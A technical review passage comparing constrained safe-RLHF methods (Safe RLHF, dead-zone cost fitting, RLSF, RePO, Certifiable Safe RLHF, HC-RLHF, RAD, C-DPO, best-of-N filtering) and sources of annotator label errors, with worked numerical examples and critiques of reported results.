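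This seems to contradict the earlier finding that a classifier makes a worse cost than the combined loss, but the two classifiers were very different. Pandit and colleagues started from a chat model that had gone through safety training, which probably helps it judge meaning, and chose their examples to correct a known weakness. They also used the probability as the cost, whereas Dai and colleagues used the raw output. Nobody has yet trained both kinds of cost model from the same starting network on the same data and compared the resulting policies, so we don't know whether harm rankings add anything once the labels are good.

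One advantage of using a probability as the cost is that its average estimates the share of responses that are unsafe. A limit of 0.02 means about one unsafe response in fifty, provided the probabilities are accurate, which is easier to discuss than an average of −3 on a scale without units. But a probability can't exceed 1, so an insult and a recipe for nerve gas can both score 0.99 and count equally in the average. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't capture degrees of harm and suggest severity scales as a next step.

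### When rare disasters dominate the average

The complaint so far has been that learned costs are too high. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the same kind of loss makes them too low. They worked mainly with simulated robots, where a run can last 1,000 steps and the true cost might be the number of collisions. Collisions tend to cluster, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is often still in a tight spot and soon hits another. Most runs therefore have few collisions while a handful have very many, which statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. Those few runs contribute much of the average cost, which has to stay below the limit.

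According to Li and colleagues, costs fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula are distributed roughly symmetrically. The learned costs can rank the runs correctly but still have too low an average, because they understate how bad the worst runs are. A policy can then stay within the cost limit as measured by the learned costs but exceed it under the true costs.

With the logistic function, an "unsafe" label pushes a run's cost up with a strength of 0.27 when the cost is 1, but only 0.007 when it is 5. Once the model gives a run a high probability of being unsafe, the label hardly changes its cost, whether the robot exceeded the limit by one collision or by a hundred. Comparisons between two unsafe runs also have little effect once the gap between their costs is large enough to predict the answer.

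The proposed remedy is a dead zone, a strip of width δ just above zero that unsafe runs should stay clear of. The loss for a safe run remains −ln σ(−C), but for an unsafe run it changes from −ln σ(C) to

−ln σ(C − δ).

With δ = 1, an unsafe run with a cost of 1 is treated as being as wrong as one with a cost of 0 would be without δ. The table shows how strongly fitting pushes up the cost of an unsafe run.

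| Current cost of an unsafe run | Push without a dead zone | Push with a dead zone of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues prove that the push on an unsafe run is always stronger with the dead zone than without it. Given the same starting point and step size, the run's cost is therefore higher after every training step, and more of the learned costs exceed any given positive value. They describe this as recovering the heavy tail.

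The proof shows only that the costs of unsafe runs move up, which would be equally true of any positive δ, including one that is far too large. It doesn't show that the resulting costs match the true distribution. It also considers only the label term and treats each run's cost as a free variable. The dead zone adds the same margin to a run that barely exceeds the limit as to a catastrophe, because a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish them. It can therefore make up for a missing tail by raising the average cost, but it doesn't reproduce the tail.

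Li and colleagues tested whether the correction is about the right size on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks with known costs. In three of them, a robot has to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. The other three are Goal, Push and Button. In Goal, the robot drives to a target past obstacles. In Push, it also has to move a box there, and in Button, it has to press the right button while some of the obstacles move. The table gives the true average cost at the end of training, over five runs with different random seeds.

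| Task | Limit | True cost known | Standard fit | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

Policies trained with the standard fit exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. The excess is smaller than the variation between runs on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but it is clear on the three navigation tasks. Policies trained on the true cost also ended slightly above the limit on three tasks, so an overshoot of a few per cent is only weak evidence of a fault in the cost model. The overshoot on Goal was 35%, which is strong evidence. The average learned cost on that task was 0.12, almost exactly at its limit of 0, so the policy appeared safe during training.

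Test accuracy was also a poor guide to which cost model was better. On Button, the standard model classified 82% of cases correctly and the one with the dead zone 80%, but the policy trained on the standard model exceeded the limit by about eleven collisions per run.

The dead zone reduced reward only slightly on Goal, where the policy earned 23.4 against 23.5 with the true cost, but by a third on Push (3.2 against 4.8). In tests on both, a width of 0.1 was too small to help much, and a width of 2 made the policy too cautious and distorted the costs. Li and colleagues compared the learned costs with the true ones and found that a width of 1 worked best, but a developer who needs to learn the costs won't have true ones to compare against.

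Of the 20,000 queries for each task, 18,000 are used to fit the cost model before the policy starts training. In a second stage, the remaining 2,000 cover runs by the current policy. After each new batch, the program compares the share of runs that the cost model considers unsafe with the share that the annotator labelled unsafe, and adjusts δ to bring the two closer. This adjustment needs only labels. Without the second stage, the true cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both above the limit, so the dead zone was not enough without labels on runs by the policy in training. The loss also includes a term that favours a wider spread of costs, to give the policy a clearer signal. Removing it lowered the final reward on Goal from 23.4 to 20.7 but barely changed the final cost.

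Li and colleagues also tested lowering the limit as an alternative to the dead zone, using the standard fit on Goal with training limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but the policies lost more reward for that reduction than with the dead zone. They also point out that in practice the true limit may exist only implicitly, in the annotators' idea of what is safe, in which case there is no known number to lower.

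A program that knew the true cost produced all of the robot labels without error. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation, and it matters here because if an annotator wrongly labels a safe run unsafe, the dead zone pushes the run's learned cost up harder than the standard loss would, and towards a higher value. The runs for the first fit also came from a policy trained on the true cost, so they probably covered the region around the limit better than runs from an untrained robot would have.

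It is less clear that chatbots need the correction. The cascade of accidents happens within a long run, while a single response usually gets one cost. Li and colleagues ran a preliminary test with a 1-billion-parameter language model and the real human labels in the Safe RLHF data. An AI judge preferred the policy's responses for harmlessness in 82.1% of comparisons when the policy was trained with the dead-zone method, and in 76.5% when it was trained with Safe RLHF. The results for helpfulness were nearly equal (80.7% and 79.4%). These figures show that the method can work on text, but not that a heavy tail was the reason.

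### Costs that count unsafe steps

Another way to give costs a fixed zero and meaningful sizes is to count unsafe steps. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* presents reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), which gives each step of a run a cost of 0 if it is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. A run's total cost is then its number of unsafe steps, and the developer states the limit in the same unit. This removes the need to infer a border from labels, but the developer has to know the limit, and every unsafe step counts the same.

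The evaluator, a person or a program, watches a whole run and then labels segments of it. A segment is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. RLSF copies each segment's label to all its steps and trains a classifier on single steps. The model could instead learn from the segment labels by multiplying the probabilities that the individual steps are safe, but over many steps the product becomes so small that the fitting is unstable. For example, if every step is safe with a probability of 0.99, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of about 0.00004.

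Many of the copied labels mark safe steps as unsafe, because a safe step often appears in a segment where something else went wrong. The opposite error doesn't occur if the evaluator is careful, since any segment with an unsafe step is labelled unsafe. With enough data, the classifier estimates the probability that a step is safe as the share of its appearances that were in safe segments. Suppose the robot crosses the same patch of open floor 400 times in safe segments and 600 times in unsafe ones. The estimate is 0.4, which is below one half, so crossing the floor gets a cost of 1 although it is harmless.

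The learned cost can therefore be too high but not too low, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true one. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* proves this, assuming the feedback covers every situation the policy can reach. The Bradley–Terry fits lack this kind of guarantee. But the guarantee also holds for a cost model that labels everything unsafe. Only single-step segments rule out the overestimate completely, and they require the most work from the evaluator.

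To limit that work, RLSF sends the evaluator only runs that contain at least a set number of new situations. The program converts each situation into a short binary code, so that similar situations share a code, and counts a situation as new if its code has not yet appeared in the feedback. The reasoning is that the classifier is most likely to be wrong where it has no data. As the policy settles into a routine, fewer runs qualify, so the number of queries falls without a preset schedule. In a comparison averaged over three runs of each method, this rule used about 1,950 queries and did better than choosing at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, each with a budget of 2,000.

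With labels for whole runs, RLSF came close to training on the true cost in some tasks. On Walker2d it earned a reward of 2,783, compared with 2,947 for the best run with a known cost, and it almost never exceeded the speed limit. For Goal, Push and the driving tasks, the researchers used one-step segments instead. They did this in Goal and Push because the robot touches the small obstacles only briefly. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy is so unsafe that every longer segment would be labelled unsafe. With one-step segments and a cost limit of 40, RLSF earned 24.7 on Goal at a true cost of 35.1, close to the 26.2 of the best run with a known cost.

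In Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison, RLSF was far too cautious. On Goal, with a limit of 20, its true cost was 8.2, but it earned a reward of 5.8, compared with 23.5 for training on the true cost. On Button, its reward was negative. The learned cost on Goal stayed near 90, so training kept penalising the robot as if it were behaving dangerously. Li and colleagues attribute this to feedback on long segments, where the theory predicts overestimates. The comparison is a fair test of what whole-run labels can achieve, but the method's developers ran it differently on Goal and Push, where their better results required a judgement for every step of the runs they selected.

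A cost that depends only on the surroundings can serve more than one robot. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, the researchers learned a cost for the Goal task with Point, a simple robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards. They left out the readings about the robot's own movement, then used the learned cost to train a four-legged robot called Doggo without any new feedback. Averaged over three runs, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 at a true cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 at 40.9 when it trained on the true cost. The cost limit was 40 in both cases.

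## Training a policy against both models

After fitting a reward model and a cost model, a developer still needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose the developer is choosing between three policies, and within each policy, every response gets the same reward and the same cost. The numbers in this example are invented, and the cost limit is 0.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, answers everything | 6 | 3 |
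| B, answers with care | 3 | −0.5 |
| C, refuses almost everything | 1 | −3 |

Of the three policies, B is the best that meets the limit. The simplest rule, maximising reward − w × cost for a fixed weight w, cannot select B, because B beats A only if w is above 0.857 and beats C only if w is below 0.8. As w rises, the best policy under this rule changes directly from A to C at a weight of 0.833.

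A limit on the average cost has a different weakness. A policy that answers like A half the time and like C the other half has an average cost of 0 and an average reward of 3.5. It meets the limit and has a higher average reward than B, so it solves the constrained problem better, even though half its responses are unsafe.

### What a constraint adds to a fixed weight

In language model training, a fixed weight works better than this example suggests, because the KL penalty keeps the policy from always giving the same response. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best policy for a weight λ on cost follows the same formula as in ordinary RLHF, with r − λ × c in place of the reward. With the right λ, this policy solves the constrained problem exactly. Suppose A, B and C are three responses to one prompt, the starting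 model gives each of them equally often, and β is 1. With a weight of 0.808, the best policy gives A 37% of the time, B 31% and C 32%, for an average cost of 0. With a weight of 0.7, the average cost is 0.67, which is well over the limit.

So a good fixed weight exists, but nobody knows it before training, and it changes whenever the developer refits either model. A constraint is more practical because training can search for the weight automatically.

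### The training loop in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues initially aim for every response to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every response a language model might write, so they use a less strict constraint that limits the expected cost.

In each step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model and the cost model each score every complete response. The policy then learns from these scores by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, here 10%. The signal for a response is in effect

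(r − λ × c) / (1 + λ) − (β / 2) × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the signal at a steady size. Reward and cost each have a weight of one half when λ = 1, and weights of one fifth and four fifths, respectively, when λ = 4.

The last term comes from the KL penalty, which Dai and colleagues split in an unusual way, subtracting half from the reward and adding half to the cost. After the division by 1 + λ, the two halves combine to β/2 whatever the value of λ, which is 0.05 with their β of 0.1. If they had put the whole penalty into the reward, its strength would have been β / (1 + λ), falling from 0.05 at λ = 1 to 0.01 at λ = 9. The penalty would then have limited drift least when λ was large and the pressure to reduce cost was greatest. A separate imitation loss on the original demonstrations also helps preserve what the model learned from them.

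Between policy updates, the program adjusts the Lagrange multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × J,

where J is the average cost minus the threshold and α is a step size. The average is a moving one over recent responses. Take λ = 1, α = 0.04, a threshold of −3 and an average cost of −1. J is then 2, so ln λ rises from 0 to 0.08 and λ from 1 to 1.083. If the average cost were −4, J would be −1 and λ would fall to 0.961.

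Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. But λ also appears on the right-hand side of the update, so a large λ changes faster than a small one. If J stays at 2, ten updates raise λ from 1 to about 4, but from 0.25 to only 0.31. Training therefore reacts slowly to new violations after a long safe period has lowered λ.

The search can also overshoot. In the example with three uniform policies, a multiplier below 0.833 favours A, whose high cost drives the multiplier up until C becomes the best policy. C's low cost then drives it down again. The policy meets the cost limit on average over training, but the developer releases only one version, which may come from either phase. Pandit and colleagues make this objection to Safe RLHF, and add that averaging a large model's parameters over training is not a practical solution. The KL penalty reduces these swings by making the policy shift gradually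 between kinds of response instead of jumping.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round.

Helpfulness improved as well. Dai and colleagues used pairwise judgements to calculate Elo ratings for the original model and the three trained ones. The table shows the share of comparisons that the final model should win against the original, based on its gain in Elo rating.

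| Judge | Helpfulness: Elo gain | Expected wins | Harmlessness: Elo gain | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 364 | 89% | 238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 80% | 268 | 82% |

These gains are large, and people and GPT-4 agree on their direction, but it is less clear how much of them comes from the constraint. Each round also brought new labels, newly fitted models and, from the second round on, new attack prompts. Any sensible training method would probably have benefited from these additions, and Dai and colleagues did not run three rounds of ordinary RLHF with the same new data for comparison.

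The test set also somewhat favours the trained policies. It contains a tenth of the attack prompts from each round, so the training data covered the same styles of attack, written by the same team. All the trained policies started from one base model, which was unsafe enough to leave a lot of room for improvement.

A more direct test of the multiplier compared it with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged each policy's responses against those of Alpaca-7B.

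Liu, Zheng and Sun's result implies that some fixed weight should do as well as the multiplier if training works perfectly. The comparison tested only seven weights, with wide gaps between them, and in the three-response example a difference of 0.1 was enough to break the limit. The comparison is therefore good evidence that guessing the weight is wasteful, but it doesn't prove that a fixed weight can't work. A developer who knows a suitable weight from an earlier run and has not changed the models could reasonably keep it and avoid the swings.

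### Penalising each unsafe response

The even mixture of A and C shows how very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

Their method, RePO, replaces each response's cost c with max(c, 0) before averaging, so a refusal with a cost of −10 counts as 0 and can't offset another response's positive cost. Pandit and colleagues also use a penalty that is zero below the limit, but they apply it after averaging, so negative costs can still offset positive ones. The table shows the difference for a weight of 2.

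| Quantity to maximise | A | B | C | Even mixture of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward − 2 × average cost | 0 | 4 | **7** | 3.5 |
| Reward − 2 × max(average cost, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 | **3.5** |
| Reward − 2 × average of max(cost, 0) | 0 | **3** | 1 | 0.5 |

The ordinary weighted sum selects C, Pandit and colleagues' penalty selects the mixture, and RePO selects B, which is what the developer wanted.

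In practice, RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses by the sign of the cost. It trains the policy on the helpfulness reward alone for safe responses, and again on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for unsafe ones. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average of the positive costs. It never falls, and the developer sets a maximum to keep it from growing too large.

Peng and colleagues prove that the rectified problem is equivalent to requiring a cost of at most 0 for every response. However, the proof lets the penalty λ grow without limit, while the algorithm caps it. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so a few unsafe responses will always remain. These keep raising λ, which will reach the cap with enough training. The cap then acts as a fixed weight on unsafe responses, chosen by the developer. Its exact value matters less than that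 of an ordinary fixed weight, because B wins in the table's last row for any weight above 1.

Peng and colleagues trained two models with RePO and compared them with Safe RLHF. The cost model from Safe RLHF scored responses to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4 judged responses to a second, mostly different set.

| Policy | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
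|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The fifth row is a clear case of compensation. Safe RLHF brought the smaller model's average cost down to −6.92, but the cost model still classified almost a quarter of its responses as unsafe. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a policy whose average cost already met the limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training on the average cost did not make the policy any safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

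Some of RePO's lead may come from stricter training overall, because its policies also have a lower average cost, especially on the smaller model. Nobody tested Safe RLHF with a cost limit low enough to match. The cost model's scores are also biased in favour of both methods, because both used that model in training. GPT-4, which was not used in training, also rated RePO higher, by more than 20 percentage points on both the smaller and the larger model.

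The average costs in the table suggest that RePO did not leave many responses with costs just below zero, where the cost model is least reliable. This was a risk because a safe response gains nothing under RePO from becoming safer.

### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit and colleagues call their method Certifiable Safe RLHF. It maximises

average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0),

with d as the limit and λ fixed throughout training. A fixed weight in the ordinary weighted sum has to be just right. Here it only has to be large enough. In the example, any λ above 0.833 gives the same solution, the even mixture of A and C. This removes the swings of the multiplier and one quantity that the developer would otherwise have to tune, although the penalty itself can flicker on and off when the average cost is close to the limit.

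The certificate is a theorem that if no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max / ε, the best policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. For example, with rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance ε of 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000.

The bound is too small by a factor of two when rewards can be negative. Suppose λ is 1,000 and there are only two policies. The first has a reward of +10 and exceeds the limit by 0.015, and the second has a reward of −10 and meets the limit. The penalty on the first is 15, which leaves it with −5, still better than −10. The first policy is therefore chosen, even though it exceeds the limit by more than the 0.01 the bound allows. The theorem holds for rewards between 0 and R_max, but if rewards can be negative, the developer needs to double λ.

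The certificate has more serious limitations. It applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. Pandit and colleagues also used a moderate λ without knowing R_max, so the theorem does not cover the policies they trained. The certificate also concerns only the average. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that constraining every response would turn training into a brittle search for the single worst violation. RePO avoids this by averaging the positive costs.

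In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, with ties counted as half a win, Certifiable Safe RLHF won 54% against Safe RLHF for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. On 120 prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training, it gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. But the new method's own cost model judged those responses, and the two policies differ in both the cost model and the penalty. The experiment with a swapped cost model showed that a better cost model alone accounts for a good part of the improvement. The fixed penalty is attractive mainly because it is simple. It suits a developer who cares about an average rate, such as the share of unsafe responses, and has a cost model that measures it.

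### A safety test after training

All of these methods estimate the average cost from the responses seen during training, and a policy can look safe on those responses by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which therefore sets some prompts aside and uses them only once, to test the policy after training.

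In the test, the policy responds to m unseen prompts, and the program calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

U = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m).

The factor t depends on δ, the accepted risk of a wrong pass, and is about 1.28 when δ = 10% and m is large. If U is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy, and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

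Suppose the limit is 0 and the costs of 4,000 test responses have a standard deviation of 10. The margin is then 1.28 × 10 / √4000 = 0.20. A policy with an average cost of −0.5 passes because U is −0.3. A policy with an average cost of −0.1 fails because U is 0.1, which means its true average may still be above the limit.

To avoid failing at the last step, HC-RLHF trains under a stricter constraint, which requires the average cost plus K times the standard deviation to stay below the limit. K includes extra safety factors because training repeatedly evaluates policies on the same data, and would otherwise find policies that only look safe on that data. With batches of 64 responses and the factors Chittepu and colleagues chose, K is about 0.69. If the standard deviation is 10, the average cost must stay below −6.9 during training, instead of 0.

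The probability that the algorithm returns a policy whose average cost is too high is guaranteed to be at most δ. This guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and that the test is run only once. If a developer kept training and testing new policies until one passed, the risk would grow with each test. With ten unsafe candidates, each with a 10% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

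Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times with δ = 10%, and none of the resulting policies exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 30 successes in a row would be only 4%, so this result supports the guarantee. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so their safety came from the strict training constraint, and the test was never needed to reject an unsafe policy.

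A second experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters and limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with a single run per limit. Policies trained with HC-RLHF met all five limits, while those trained with Safe RLHF missed only −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF's response in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29.

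A subtler problem is that Chittepu and colleagues fitted the cost model to comparisons alone, without the safety-label terms. A limit of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning, and the test gives high confidence about an average on an arbitrary scale. This is easy to fix, because the same test works with a cost model fitted to safety labels, or with new labels from people in place of learned costs. The test also works after any training method. It is most useful when someone has to decide whether to release a policy and returning to the previous one is acceptable.

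### Constraints on the whole range of costs

The upper bound in HC-RLHF still applies to the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that compares the policy's full distribution of costs with that of a reference policy, usually the starting model.

The idea behind it is stochastic dominance. Sort the costs of both policies from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank. The new policy is safer in this sense if its cost is no higher at any rank. Suppose four typical responses have these costs:

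| Rank | Reference policy | New policy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Worst | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Average | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

The average has improved, but the worst response has become worse, so the new policy does not dominate the reference.

Many pairs of policies cannot be compared by dominance, so RAD does not impose it directly. It averages only the improvements, here (3 + 3 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 2.25, and requires the result to be at least κ. With κ = 2, the new policy passes even though its worst response is more harmful than before. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the constraint guarantees a safer policy if no rank gets worse. They report that such reversals, which the constraint allows, typically approach zero near the end of training.

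Weighting the ranks offers some protection. If only the worst quarter counts, the improvement in the example is 0 and the policy fails. This weighting controls the average cost of the worst responses. Banks use the same measure for financial losses and call it conditional value at risk (CVaR). Other weightings increase smoothly towards the worst ranks, and equal weights give the ordinary average again.

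Training against such a constraint requires calculating how a small change in one response's cost affects the result. RAD does this with a smoothed matching between the two sets of costs. Each response receives a bonus for every rank whose cost is at least as high as its own, and the size of the bonus depends on how much that rank matters. A multiplier balances the bonuses against the reward, as in Safe RLHF.

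Chittepu and colleagues tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with three runs per weighting. According to the cost model, 55% of responses were safe before Safe RLHF and 93% were safe after it. They also tested on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows four of the weightings.

| Ranks that count in RAD | Safe, by cost model | HarmBench, against Safe RLHF: safer / tie / less safe |
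|---|---|---|
| All equally | 92% (± 5) | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| One chosen rank | 88% (± 10) | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| Only the worst (CVaR) | 97% (± 0) | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| All, rising exponentially towards the worst | 96% (± 1) | 28% / 52% / 20% |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but two of the seven weightings produced fewer. The gain seems to come from weighting the worst responses rather than from considering the whole distribution. The CVaR policy had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, which is an expected tradeoff, and its responses earned a lower reward more often than not. With exponential weights, helpfulness was about the same as with Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, the CVaR policy's four-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs, while the eight-point lead with exponential weights is somewhat more convincing.

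This cost model was also trained without safety labels. That matters less for the constraint, because adding the same number to all costs shifts both policies' costs equally, but it does affect the percentages of responses counted as safe. RAD also depends more than the other methods on the size of the highest costs. Learned costs mostly reflect how consistently people judge a response, so the responses with the highest costs may only be the most obviously bad ones.

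The choice of method should therefore depend on the kind of harm. A limit on the average cost is adequate for small harms that add up, such as rude replies. RePO's penalty fits better where any single unsafe response could injure someone, and it mainly needs the cost model to get the sign of the cost right. Giving more weight to the highest-cost responses makes sense if annotators have graded the severity of harm, so that a higher cost means a worse outcome.

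### Without reinforcement learning

Constrained training with PPO takes a lot of compute because it needs six networks: the policy, the starting model, the reward model, the cost model, and two that predict reward and cost partway through a response. Direct preference optimisation avoids most of these networks for ordinary preferences, and Liu, Zheng and Sun extend it to include a safety limit. Their method, C-DPO, still uses a reward model and a cost model, but only to relabel an existing dataset.

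For a chosen λ, the program scores each response in a pair as r − λ × c, where r is its reward and c is its cost. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to draw a new preference for each pair and runs DPO on the new labels. For example, one answer to the medication question might give exact doses, with a reward of 3 and a cost of +1, while another gives general information, with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1.

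| λ | Score of exact doses | Score of general information | Probability that exact doses win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 55% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 27% |

After training, the program measures the average cost of the policy's own responses. If the average is above the limit, the program raises λ, relabels the data and trains again. Each value of λ therefore requires a complete DPO run, though this takes much less compute than a PPO run.

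Liu and colleagues compared C-DPO with a published Safe RLHF policy on 2,000 prompts, with five responses to each and a cost limit of 0.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 (± 19.72) |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 (± 18.63) |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 (± 10.14) |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 (± 12.41) |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 (± 16.70) |

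Liu and colleagues consider the last policy the best, because it has the highest reward of those that meet the limit. However, it meets the limit only on average. Its costs have a mean of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70, so close to half the responses would have a positive cost if the costs were spread evenly around the mean. The policy with λ = 1 is the more sensible choice for a chatbot. The comparison with Safe RLHF is unfair, because C-DPO started from Llama 2 and the Safe RLHF policy from the older Alpaca-7B.

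SACPO, another method without reinforcement learning, applies DPO twice in succession, once for safety and once for helpfulness, with a setting that balances the two. In tests by Peng and colleagues, its results varied with the starting model. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 80.7% of SACPO's responses safe and GPT-4 rated 59.5% safe. The figures for Safe RLHF were 90.6% and 51.2%, so the two sets of ratings, made mostly on different prompts, rank the policies in opposite order. On Llama3.2-3B, SACPO gained more reward than any other method, but its average cost stayed above the limit at 4.12, and GPT-4 rated only 25.0% of its responses safe.

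Direct methods therefore suit a developer with a good dataset, a limited budget and a way to check the resulting policy. The check is essential because a fixed dataset may not cover the new policy's outputs.

For robots, learning from a fixed set of recordings is riskier still, because errors add up over a run. If the learned cost is too low by 0.01 at every step, the total for 1,000 steps is too low by 10, or half of a 20-collision limit. Without new runs, the mistake stays hidden until the robot is in use. In Li and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, policies for two tasks met the limit only when training included labels on runs by the current policy. Training from recordings alone is reasonable mainly where trying out a half-trained robot would be dangerous.

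### Choosing among responses after training

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use the two models when a user asks a question. In the simplest version, best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N candidate responses, the program discards those that the cost model classifies as unsafe, and the user gets the remaining response with the highest reward. If none is left, the system refuses. Pandit and colleagues offer a safety guarantee based on best-of-N sampling, and report that ten candidates were enough in their tests.

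Checking each sampled response against a cost limit enforces the limit on every response, which no training method can guarantee. It also lets a developer set a strict limit for children and a looser one for pharmacists with the same policy. If 30% of the policy's responses to a prompt are safe, ten samples have a 97% chance of including at least one safe response. If an attack reduces that share to 1%, the chance falls to 10%, and the system will usually have to refuse.

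But more candidates also mean more chances for the cost model to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe responses. If all ten candidates are unsafe, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through and the user will see an unsafe response. The filter therefore works best on top of a policy that is already fairly safe. Writing ten responses to every question also costs about ten times as much as writing one, so for a heavily used chatbot it soon becomes cheaper to train the policy again.

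## Wrong and inconsistent labels: measuring and correcting them

Some of the labels used to train reward and cost models are mistakes, meaning that the annotator would change them after a careful second look. An unusual label that the annotator would stand by does not count. The kind of mistake matters as much as the number, because occasionally pressing the wrong key adds noise that largely averages out, while an annotator who always wrongly prefers the longer answer teaches the model to reward length.

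### Where mistakes come from

Skimming was not linked to disagreement between annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which covered only judgments of helpfulness. Three crowdworkers compared each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. The screen blurred all text except where the mouse pointed, so the program could record what each person read. Annotators who agreed had looked at 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had looked at 57%. Annotators rarely skipped words near the start of a response but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they went on to reject. This may do little harm to helpfulness labels, because readers can often recognise a poor answer early. Skipping the end is riskier when judging harm, because one dangerous sentence there can decide the label.

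Unclear material is another source of labeling errors. Short clips of the game Qbert may have confused the annotators in 2017, and text can confuse people too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had scored the same response twice, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a response that only repeated the user's prompt 47 once and 1 another time. The 47 suggests careless reading. The researchers attribute only four of the 44 cases to carelessness or confusion, and they think the annotator had no settled preference in most of the others.

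Annotators' standards can also change over time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and most changes were to a neighbouring score. The annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images portrayed people, though the images were clear enough. This is evidence from only one person, but if a whole team became stricter in this way, the border between safe and unsafe would move during data collection, and the cost model would learn a mixture of the old border and the new one.

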